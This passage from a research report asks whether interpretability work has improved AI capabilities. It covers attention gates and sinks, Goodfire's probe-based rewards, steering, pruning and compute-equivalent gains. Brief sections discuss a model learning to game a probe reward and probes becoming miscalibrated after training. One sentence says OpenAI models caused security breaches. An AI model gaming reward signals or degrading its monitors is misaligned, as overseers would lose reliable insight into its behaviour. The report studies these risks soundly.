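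The gate helped most when the models were extended to handle longer texts than they were trained on. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, it made almost no difference up to 32,000 tokens, the longest texts used in training (79.8 against 79.5). The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model represents position. At that length, the ungated model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The extension also made the ungated model worse on shorter texts. Its score at 32,000 tokens fell to 37.9, against 72.9 with the gate. So the gate mostly protected the model from damage caused by the extension, and a developer who trains on longer texts would presumably gain less from it.

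### Which came first, the gate or the explanation?

The Qwen team cites the research on sinks, but the design of its study suggests that it was not looking for a way to remove them. The researchers put gates in five places, including on the queries, on the keys and after the heads' outputs had been combined. Someone trying only to let a head turn off its output would have little reason to test most of these. The researchers said they ran the study because many recent designs contained gates whose effect nobody had isolated. One of these designs uses a gate to choose among several versions of a head, and they found that much of the benefit remained when there was only one version.

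Their results also show that gating can improve a model without eliminating the sink. Gating the values achieved more than three quarters of the best gate's reduction in perplexity, and sharing one gate among all heads achieved 85% of it, yet both left about 30% of attention on the first token. A gate that could never fall below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the reduction and left the sink almost intact.

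Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation for much of the gain. A head multiplies each token's state by one matrix to get the values, mixes the values across tokens, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With nothing nonlinear in between, the two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, which is restricted because everything has to pass through the head's 128 numbers. A gate between them lets the head compute things that no single matrix could. If this is right, other nonlinear steps in the same place should also help, and they do. Rescaling each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving two thirds of the best gate's improvement. A gate placed after the second matrix hardly helped.

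The sink analysis more plausibly explains the rest. The gates that worked best were the ones that removed the sink. Their values were usually close to zero and depended on the current token, so they could block irrelevant material. The team suspects that ungated models fail after their context is stretched because they rely on sinks that can't adjust to the new positions, but it acknowledges that it has no rigorous theory of this.

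Understanding the problem had been enough to suggest a similar gate two years earlier. In 2023, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort used gates to reduce extreme attention and large activations in BERT and in image models, mainly to make the models easier to compress. Qiu and colleagues name that paper, "Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing", as their closest predecessor. Qiu and colleagues added evidence that the gate improved large language models trained on trillions of tokens, and getting that evidence took a great deal of computing power.

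### Designs that started from the sink

If softmax creates sinks because the weights must sum to one, the direct remedy is to change the softmax. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator, so that the weights could sum to less than one. A more flexible version adds a learned number b for each head:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / (e^b + sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens).

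If we remove the first token from the example and set b to 5, the other four tokens share only 2.6% of the weight, and the output is 0.13, the same as with the sink.

Xiao and colleagues tested two remedies on models with 160 million parameters. Miller's version still relied on several initial tokens when streaming. A model trained with a special sink token at the start of every text needed only that token. Its perplexity was 18.01, compared with 18.05 for an ordinary model with four initial tokens. These two models did about equally well on seven standard tests, so the sink token simplified streaming without making the model noticeably more capable.

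OpenAI used the learned number in its first open-weight reasoning models, released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the number as a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax, which allows the head to "pay no attention to any tokens". OpenAI calls this "similar to" Miller's proposal and to attention sinks, and cites earlier work on both. MIT HAN Lab takes the citation as an acknowledgement that the design came from StreamingLLM. That reading may be a little strong, but the influence is better documented for this design than for the gate.

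The bias is probably especially useful in half of these models' layers, where each token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The first token soon falls outside that window, as it did in Xiao's failed shortcut. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the bias accounts for 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't compare it with a model that lacks the bias, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the bias helped. MIT HAN Lab speculates that it made the models easier to compress.

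### What released models use, and how much it helps

Model developers adopted the gate quickly. The Qwen3-Next models use it, according to the conference version of the Qwen paper, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Gated Attention*, Raschka also finds it in Qwen3.5 and in Trinity Large, which has no recurrent layers. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 24 gated attention layers. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the gates in those layers but changes the attention so that each token attends to at most 2,048 others.

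| Model | Component | Layers that have it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Learned term in the softmax | 36 of 36 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Output gate | 12 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Output gate | 15 of 60 |
| Trinity Large | Output gate | 60 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 | Output gate | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gate with sparse attention | 24 of 93 |

In the Qwen and Kimi models, the gated layers are the full or sparse attention layers of a hybrid architecture. Raschka points out that the gate acts after attention has been computed, so it doesn't reduce the size of the cache or the compute that full attention requires.

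Adoption shows that developers thought the gate's benefits outweighed a small drawback, but an independent test found that it barely improved perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The gate cut their measure of how common sinks were from 46.0% to 4.5%. Perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0, a proportional drop similar to that in Qwen's smaller dense models. The extra rescaling step left the sinks in place but lowered perplexity more, to 9.8.

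Their experiments also cast doubt on the idea that sinks are a defect. Sinks became more common when training went well, rising to 63.3% in a model that had trained on twice as much text and predicted it better. Adding gates removed the sinks only when the gates responded to the model's current state, not when they were fixed or depended only on a token's position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a kind of gate, which the model learns because its designers did not supply one. If so, replacing it with a purpose-built gate would be a modest improvement, since the model could already do most of what that gate does.

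It is unknown whether the gate has the same effect at the context lengths Kimi K3 can handle. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Moonshot published test scores for texts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks. In their experiments, the gate did not reproduce the effect Qwen reported, and removing a sink did not reliably make a model use its context more evenly. But their models had only about a million parameters, so the failure to reproduce Qwen's effect is weak evidence about large models.

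Researchers are still working out why the gate suppresses sinks. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) call Qwen's account "largely phenomenological", meaning it describes the effect without explaining it. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary in a shared pattern. After correcting for the overall shrinking of the output, the researchers found that the gate in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters preserved 74% of the strength of the patterns most closely tied to sinks and 94.5% of the strength of those least tied to them. Replacing each head's separate gate values with their average removed most of this difference. The analysis appeared in November 2026, eighteen months after the Qwen team published the gate and well after several developers had built it into their models.

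## Can interpretability tools improve training or get more from a finished model?

Engineers can also apply interpretability tools to a model without designing a new architecture. So far this has mostly made models more reliable or cheaper to train and run. The best-documented results come from small and medium-sized open models, and none of these results extended what frontier models can do.

Interest in such uses is growing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Goodfire, a startup founded to apply interpretability, raised $150 million in early 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two Goodfire leaders.

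### Choosing what a model learns from its data

Goodfire's most ambitious plan, which it calls intentional design, is to let developers decide what a model learns from each training example. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of a text that does basic maths in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training gives developers no way to teach the model the maths without the pirate speech.

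Intentional design starts by finding out what an example would teach. The calculation behind gradient descent also shows, for each token, how changes in the model's activations would affect its prediction error. Goodfire compares this gradient with the features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model. For each feature it computes

score = average over tokens of [feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)].

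The dot product measures how far the gradient lies along the feature's direction. Suppose a pirate-speech feature has activations of 3 and 1 on two tokens, with dot products of 0.5 and 0.1. Its score is (1.5 + 0.1)/2, or 0.8. A feature inactive on both tokens scores 0. The features have plain-English labels, so the scores give a readable list of what the example affects. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", neither of which has much to do with maths.

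Getting a model to learn only the chosen items is harder. Goodfire reports that the obvious method, deleting the part of the gradient that points in the direction representing pirate speech, fails. Pirate speech still improves the model's fit to the data, so training produces another representation of it. For this reason, Goodfire's rule is to avoid methods that work against gradient descent.

In preventative steering, which Goodfire names as one of its inspirations, the researcher adds the direction for the unwanted trait, here pirate speech, to the model's activations during training. The added direction already makes the model sound like a pirate, so training doesn't need to change the weights much to produce that effect. When the researcher stops adding the direction after training, much of the pirate speech should disappear, while the model keeps the maths it learned.

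Goodfire gives no measurements for the pirate example and concedes that simpler methods might work. A developer could generate maths texts in ordinary English, or train the model to prefer ordinary solutions over pirate ones. Intentional design is supposed to need no extra data. Someone could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the training program would use the comment to change the weights.

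That would matter for capabilities as well as safety. Reinforcement learning usually gives the model a single number for each attempt and leaves out everything else an expert could have said about it. A method that used that extra feedback might teach a model as much from far fewer examples, and Goodfire expects "a dramatically better return to scale". It has not yet demonstrated this. Goodfire says its techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits, but it still has to deal with features whose meaning changes during training and with long sequences of actions that produce more material than its tools can interpret.

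Goodfire has also worked on training data. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit lab that releases its training data and code along with its models, described how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples used in preference training. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the stage's broader capability gains. A developer who can do this loses less capability when removing a fault, but the gains still come from ordinary training.

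### Using probes as rewards

The most detailed test of Goodfire's approach concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can easily check the answer to a maths problem, but a long factual answer may contain dozens of claims, and checking them takes a strong model with access to the web. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations could supply the score instead.

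The team, all from Goodfire, used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology and law. Google's more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. The system works as follows:

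1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it, and Gemma writes a response.
3. During training, a probe for retractions or one for corrections scores the response.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

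A model trained this way might learn to produce activations that the probe scores highly whether or not its claims are true. To prevent this, the researchers ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the responses, so the model in training could affect those activations only by changing what it wrote. Gemma also graded each response for legibility and relevance, and the program multiplied these grades by the probe's score, so a garbled response would get a low final score even if the probe rated it highly.

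The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, mostly because it inserted retractions and corrections into answers while the model was still writing them. Without these insertions, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. The insertions contributed another 35 percentage points because the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer, and the remaining 13 points came from the false claims they retracted or corrected. The system also generated 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose among them.

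Much of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma had roughly 30% fewer hallucinations when the same probes monitored it and its own corrections were inserted into the text. With the trained model, the probes still missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations. Of the 56 they caught, the model corrected about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24.

The probes did outperform the simplest alternative, asking Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10. When the researchers generated 256 responses to each hallucination, choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's grades. The activations contained information about the quality of a response that was missing from those grades.

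The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than Gemini with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,064 with Gemini. The $3,818 excludes the cost of the Gemini labels needed to train the probes. The main comparisons also leave out the usual cheap substitute for an expensive grader, a separate network trained to predict the grader's verdicts.

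The training reduced Gemma's factual errors but did not make it more capable on standard tests. Its score stayed within one point of the original on nine of ten benchmarks and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, MMLU. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the reduction in errors did not come from saying less. The evidence is weaker because Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the system could learn the same mistake and be marked correct for it, though the researchers also checked samples by hand.

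The method could affect capabilities more if it worked on other tasks that are hard to grade. Reinforcement learning has been most successful where a program can check the answer, and an accurate probe that takes little compute might extend it to tasks a program can't check. Prasad and colleagues propose, as a next step, using the method to make models less sycophantic and less wordy without hurting performance. But a probe can detect only what the model's activations already represent, and someone has to provide the labels used to train it. Probes are therefore better suited to making a model use information it already represents than to teaching it something that it doesn't represent and its graders don't know.

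Many safety researchers worry that training on interpretability signals will make those signals less reliable. In Goodfire's experiment, though, the probes remained about as good at choosing responses when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that probes can also become outdated when they aren't used as a reward. The paper trained a probe to tell whether a problem's answer could be derived, which it did with 99% accuracy on the original model, and then trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the ten runs that collapsed, the probe still scored a derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But a positive score was supposed to mean "derivable", and underivable problems now averaged between +2 and +13, so anyone who kept the original cutoff would have misread the scores.

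### Training a few parameters instead of all of them

Studies of reasoning models suggest that developers may be able to train a model to reason by changing far less of the network than they usually do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* collects evidence that, before reasoning training, base models contain directions for behaviours such as backtracking from a mistake. On this view, this training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

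*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii et al., 2025) froze all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. This added about 0.0016% to the number of parameters, yet the model matched the accuracy of fully trained versions on maths problems. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward et al., 2025) trained a similarly small add-on for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The add-on recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance that came from training every weight.

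Neither study reported a clear advantage in accuracy over full training. The methods mainly save the memory needed to train and store the changes, and interpretability research accounts for only part of that saving. Engineers have used such small add-ons since 2021 because they need few resources, and Ward and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to read what theirs had learned, not to design it.

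### Steering a finished model

If a base model already has the necessary abilities, steering might bring them out without further training. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, on base models with up to 32 billion parameters. They identified types of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and found steering directions that made a base model perform them. They then applied each direction when a reasoning model would have taken that type of step. In the best case, steering 12% of the tokens closed 91% of the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model.

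The effect is large, but the method used the reasoning model to decide when to steer, and anyone who has that model can get slightly better answers by using it directly. So although the experiment is good evidence about where reasoning ability comes from, it is weak evidence that steering can raise the best available performance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also reports that steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem, and that steering too strongly can make the model return to its original behaviour. Prompting and further training often control models better than steering does, as Orgad and colleagues pointed out.

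Another way to change a finished model is to remove some of its weights. Goodfire's researchers separated weights that mainly store memorised text from those that serve more general purposes. They did this by measuring how sharply the model's average error rises when a combination of weights changes. The error rises sharply if the combination helps with many texts, but very little if it stores a single passage. The Cognitive Revolution reports that removing the memorisation weights improved performance on some reasoning tasks. However, it also made the models worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

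### Saving memory and cutting layers

Interpretability has probably been more useful for making models cheaper to run, for example by shrinking the cache of keys and values. The cache can shrink because only some attention heads, called retrieval heads, need to retrieve specific information from far back in the text. Most of the others attend to recent tokens and the attention sink.

*DuoAttention* (2024), by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, uses this difference to save memory. It keeps the full cache for retrieval heads. For all other heads it keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, as StreamingLLM does. In a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced memory use on long texts by a factor of up to 2.55 and made generation up to 2.18 times as fast, compared with full attention. In a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose heads already share keys and values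 to save memory, the factors were at most 1.67 and 1.50. Accuracy on long texts hardly changed.

The researchers found the retrieval heads by giving every head an adjustable number that mixed full attention with the restricted kind. They then trained these numbers to keep the model's output the same while using as little full attention as possible. This selected heads better than looking at attention patterns did. The idea that heads differ in this way came from interpretability, but ordinary optimisation identified which heads were retrieval heads. The savings are likely to be smaller in hybrid models, which already use full attention in only a few layers.

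Developers can save still more computation by removing whole layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the group of consecutive layers whose output activations differed least from its input activations, then briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, they could remove as many as half of the layers before scores on question-answering tests collapsed. Simply keeping the final layer and cutting the ones just before it worked almost as well after retraining. The shortened models needed less computation to run but were no better than the originals.

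Repeating layers can make a model stronger, although the best-known example didn't rely on knowing what the layers do. To build SOLAR 10.7B in 2023, the Korean company Upstage made two copies of a 32-layer model with about 7 billion parameters. It removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then joined them into a 48-layer model. The combined model initially performed worse than the original and overtook it only after more training. By then it had about 50% more parameters than the original and had been trained on more text, either of which would normally help.

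Engineers might eventually use interpretability to decide which layers to keep or repeat. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites evidence that which layers matter most for maths is largely settled by the end of the first, general stage of training and stays the same afterwards. If this holds for other skills, a developer could locate the important layers once and use the result for every later version of the model.

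### Will Goodfire's methods reach frontier training?

Some safety researchers fear that tools like Goodfire's will speed up the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by helping AI systems improve themselves. McGrath writes that neither he nor the company is trying to build such a system. The company says it aims to guide AI towards human values and to learn from specialised scientific models that already outperform people in their own fields. Its research fits the second aim, as its papers from the first half of 2026 include work on genetic variants, the search for new materials and signs of Alzheimer's disease.

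McGrath has also argued that frontier labs are unlikely to become major customers. There are few of them, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be very large to be worth making. At that price, a lab would have good reason to develop the technique itself. Goodfire would also find it hard to fit a new method into a lab's training system without revealing how the method works.

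Critics doubt that this will keep Goodfire's methods out of frontier training. Most of the money in AI goes to frontier models, and the critics ask how else investors expect the company to earn a return. A frontier lab could also buy Goodfire, which would remove the difficulties over exclusivity and trade secrets. Some of the methods may also be easier to adopt than McGrath suggests. Using a probe to provide rewards, for example, requires changes only to the last stages of training. Goodfire's essay says the company wants methods that benefit from more computing power and are relevant to the frontier, which gives the critics some support.

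Goodfire has not promised to refuse frontier labs as customers. McGrath wants to be able to sell them monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless, and perhaps techniques that improve alignment but also make models slightly more capable. He points out that a good alignment method does no good if frontier labs never use it. But he would support training a frontier model on interpretability signals only if researchers found a reliable way to check the result independently. One proposal is to train with interpretability tools that take little compute and test with different, more thorough ones. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of its interview with them, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam accept that these training techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today.

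In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI on monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help with interpretability but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

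OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

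These events support part of each side's case. As the critics expected, a frontier lab sought Goodfire's help and considered buying the company, but Goodfire turned down the sale. Monitoring a training run also differs from using interpretability signals as rewards, and OpenAI does not mention such rewards in its description of the work. Still, debugging a frontier training run could make it more successful as well as safer. Other developers may benefit too, because Goodfire plans to publish findings from the collaboration, and any lab can already read how *Features as Rewards* works without becoming a customer.

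## How large have the gains been, and is a bigger one near?

The largest published gain with a clear link to interpretability comes from Qwen's attention gate. Adding the gate improved one model about as much as training it with 1.7 times the compute, but for another model the figure was only about 1.1 times, and only part of the gain is due to interpretability. Language models have improved far more from the switch to transformers, better data and bigger budgets. Nothing published suggests that interpretability is about to produce a gain on that scale. That doesn't rule one out, because small experiments can miss such a gain, AI agents are speeding up research, and companies don't publish everything they find.

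### What a lower perplexity is worth

Perplexity doesn't measure how much an improvement is worth to a developer, so researchers often convert the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same result. For example, a change that halves the compute needed to reach a certain loss has a gain of 2 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). Loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

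Qwen's best gate lowered the perplexity of a mixture-of-experts model from 6.026 to 5.761, so its loss fell from 1.796 to 1.751. Converting this into compute requires an assumption about how loss depends on compute. Early scaling studies found that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.05), which gives

gain = (1.796 / 1.751)^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.7.

Without the gate, the team would have needed about 1.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Hyena's 20% reduction in compute is a gain of 1.25 times by the same measure.

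This simple law lets loss fall all the way to zero, which can't happen, because even a perfect model can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A more realistic law has a floor:

loss = a × compute^(−b) + floor.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer uses such a curve. The team trains an unmodified model at several sizes, fits the curve, and calculates how much compute the unmodified model would need to match the modified one. It adopts the modification only if the gain persists across sizes and the modification does not reduce stability or test scores.

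With a floor, the gate's gain becomes ((1.796 − floor) / (1.751 − floor))^(1/b), which depends heavily on the values assumed for the floor and b. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured b at 0.093 in small transformers and cited a value of 0.154 from an earlier study that used different data.

| Floor | b | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
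| None | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.154 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.093 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.154 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.093 | 5.9 |

The floor depends on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 for their own data, but Qwen's models reached losses below 1.9, so that floor can't apply to them.

Qwen's other results help to narrow the range. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and again on 3.5 trillion, which takes 8.75 times the compute. Perplexity fell from 7.499 to 6.180. Fitting b to this result puts the gate's gain at 1.7 with no floor, 1.8 with a floor of 1.0 and 2.1 with a floor of 1.5. These figures are still rough, because the two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes and the model was not a mixture of experts. They are probably also a little high, because a developer with 8.75 times the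 compute would normally build a larger model as well, and so get more out of the extra compute.

### How much of the gain belongs to interpretability

The comparison behind the figure of 1.7 makes the gate look better than it is, because the gate adds parameters. The next table uses the simple law throughout, so its gains are mainly useful for comparison with one another.

| Comparison | Perplexity | Gain |
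|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts: no gate, then best gate | 6.026 to 5.761 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of experts: extra heads with as many parameters, then best gate | 5.953 to 5.761 | 1.4 |
| Mixture of experts: gate that can't close, then best gate | 5.900 to 5.761 | 1.3 |
| Dense, 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens: no gate, then gate | 7.363 to 7.101 | 1.4 |
| Dense, 28 layers, 3.5 trillion tokens: no gate, then gate | 6.180 to 6.130 | 1.1 |

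The third row comes closest to isolating the effect of the attention sink, because a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact. Its gain of 1.3 is roughly the most that could be credited to research on sinks in this model, and even that is generous, since the team apparently found the gate by trial and error.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A one-off gain of 1.7 equals less than three months of ordinary progress at the tenfold rate and about nine months at the twofold rate. A gain of 1.1 equals between two and seven weeks. The smaller gain hardly counts as bringing the frontier forward, but the larger one might if it held in frontier models and were due entirely to interpretability.

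The conversion leaves out some of what developers value, including the gate's benefits for training stability and long texts. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about older changes, such as better ways of rescaling activations, which saved little compute but made large models easier to train.

### Where the larger gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate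 gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, which is too high because improvements often overlap.

A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. The researchers found much of the missing efficiency when they trained both kinds of network at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They then extended the curves to the budgets of 2023:

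| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) averages the remaining factor of 2.6 over the eleven years, which gives a rate of only 0.09 a year, or about 9%.

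The figure of 352 is extrapolated from experiments whose largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters. According to Epoch AI, the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues instead used data on existing models and estimated the transformer's own gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The exact number is very uncertain, but by both methods the transformer's estimated gain is far larger than that of any later adjustment to it.

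Data may have mattered more than any recent change to the models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each year. At their largest budget, newer data brought a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The training runs were small, and Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones. They also think better recipes have mattered mainly by making bigger training runs possible, which a small-scale test would miss.

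Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on a hard multiple-choice test. Over that period, techniques shared across the industry brought a gain of 7.5, while the compute behind the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold.

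None of these large gains came from examining what a trained network computes. Engineers developed the transformer by building and testing a new design, and they found the better balance of model size and data by training many models and comparing them. The gains that interpretability has influenced look like the small adjustments that together make up the factor of 2.6.

An interpretability finding would be much more dangerous if it led to a design that scales better, as the transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose value grows with compute can seem modest in a small experiment, and that some might even make small models worse. The results for the gate show no sign of this pattern. In Qwen's 28-layer model, the gate's gain shrank slightly, from about 1.13 to 1.09, when the training text grew almost ninefold, but the training settings also changed, so this is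 weak evidence.

Interpretability could also help developers choose training data, which is where Patel and Han found the bigger gains. Goodfire has taken a step toward this with tools that trace what an example teaches a model, but it has not published a compute-equivalent gain from them.

### Has the field been harmless only because it is weak?

In 2023 the safety researcher Lawrence Chan played down the worry about H3. He said other researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but he knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He expected most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks to fail for the reason given in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that simple methods with more compute usually beat designs that rely on human insight. But Chan didn't find the record very reassuring, because so few advances of any kind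 last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

Chan's description of the record is out of date, since OpenAI's open models and Kimi K3 both contain components linked to research on sinks. These ideas have remained in use at much larger scale, which Chan had thought unlikely. But the gains measured so far have been modest.

Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, thought in 2023 that the field was "reasonably far from being dangerous to capabilities". He believed it had done little for either capabilities or safety, mostly because researchers weren't very good at it yet. He would have been surprised if his own work on how small networks learn had helped anyone build a stronger model. But he thought using interpretability to assist training from human feedback could easily improve both capabilities and safety. Goodfire has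 since tried something close to this by using probes as rewards, which reduced factual errors without raising scores on standard tests.

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, agreed that weak tools explained the lack of gains. He thought that aligning a model properly would take enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, with no training, and that anyone who understood language models that well could probably also make them far more capable. Engineers had found today's architectures mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", he argued, so these were unlikely to be anywhere near the best that the same hardware and data allow. Earlier in the year, Chan had suggested that interpretability might affect capabilities about as much as it helped safety, and that it had not yet done either because it lagged so far behind the models.

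Bushnaq's argument has two weak points. First, understanding how a model works doesn't necessarily reveal a better way to do the same job. Someone who understood GPT-2 well enough to write it out by hand might end up with exactly GPT-2. Second, engineers already have many ways to improve models, so one more may add little, whereas safety researchers have few good methods and might gain much more from the same discovery. Neither point rules out a large gain. Mamba's designers improved on earlier models partly because they knew which task those models failed at, and a fuller understanding could expose many such failures at once.

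Induction heads and attention sinks, the discoveries that influenced architectures, are simple patterns that researchers had found by the end of 2023. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which absorbed much of the later effort, have not led to a comparable change in any released model. The lack of a big gain so far doesn't settle whether one is near. It could mean that deeper understanding doesn't help capabilities, but Bushnaq would have expected the same result because researchers are still so far from writing a language model by hand.

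Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher, gives a more favourable account of the record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He writes that sustained study of attention led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and names H3 among the models that benefited from the discovery of induction heads. He also cites work on how models represent position in a text. Early transformers gave each position its own fixed code, and researchers who studied what the models did with these codes replaced them with schemes that work on much longer texts.

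Potts and Chan disagree in large part because they define interpretability differently. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition and trial and error, which covers Xiao's plots of attention in a failing model and a good deal of ordinary engineering. The gains then look larger, but they come from a much wider group than safety researchers. If interpretability means only the deliberate study of internal mechanisms, the gains are roughly those measured above. Potts said that interpretability still lacked a success story in safety, so in his view its practical contribution up to then was mostly better models.

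In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that successful interpretability could be harmful because it would also make AI more capable. In a later review, he called this claim probably wrong. He wrote that interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, and that using it to delete an ability seemed easier than using it to add one. But he would not be very surprised if it one day led to a completely new approach that learns from far less data. That would be the same kind of gain as the transformer, which the record so far would not have predicted either.

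### What the field can explain in 2026

Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they work, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers can trace a simple chain of recall, use probes to read some properties from activations, and explain in detail how small networks do arithmetic. They can't fully explain how a large model writes a program or works through a long proof.

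Sparse autoencoders show how far the tools still have to go. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which they fail:

- Some of the dictionary's entries never become active.
- Several entries may represent the same concept.
- One concept may split into narrower ones, or a narrow entry may take over cases that belong to a broader one.
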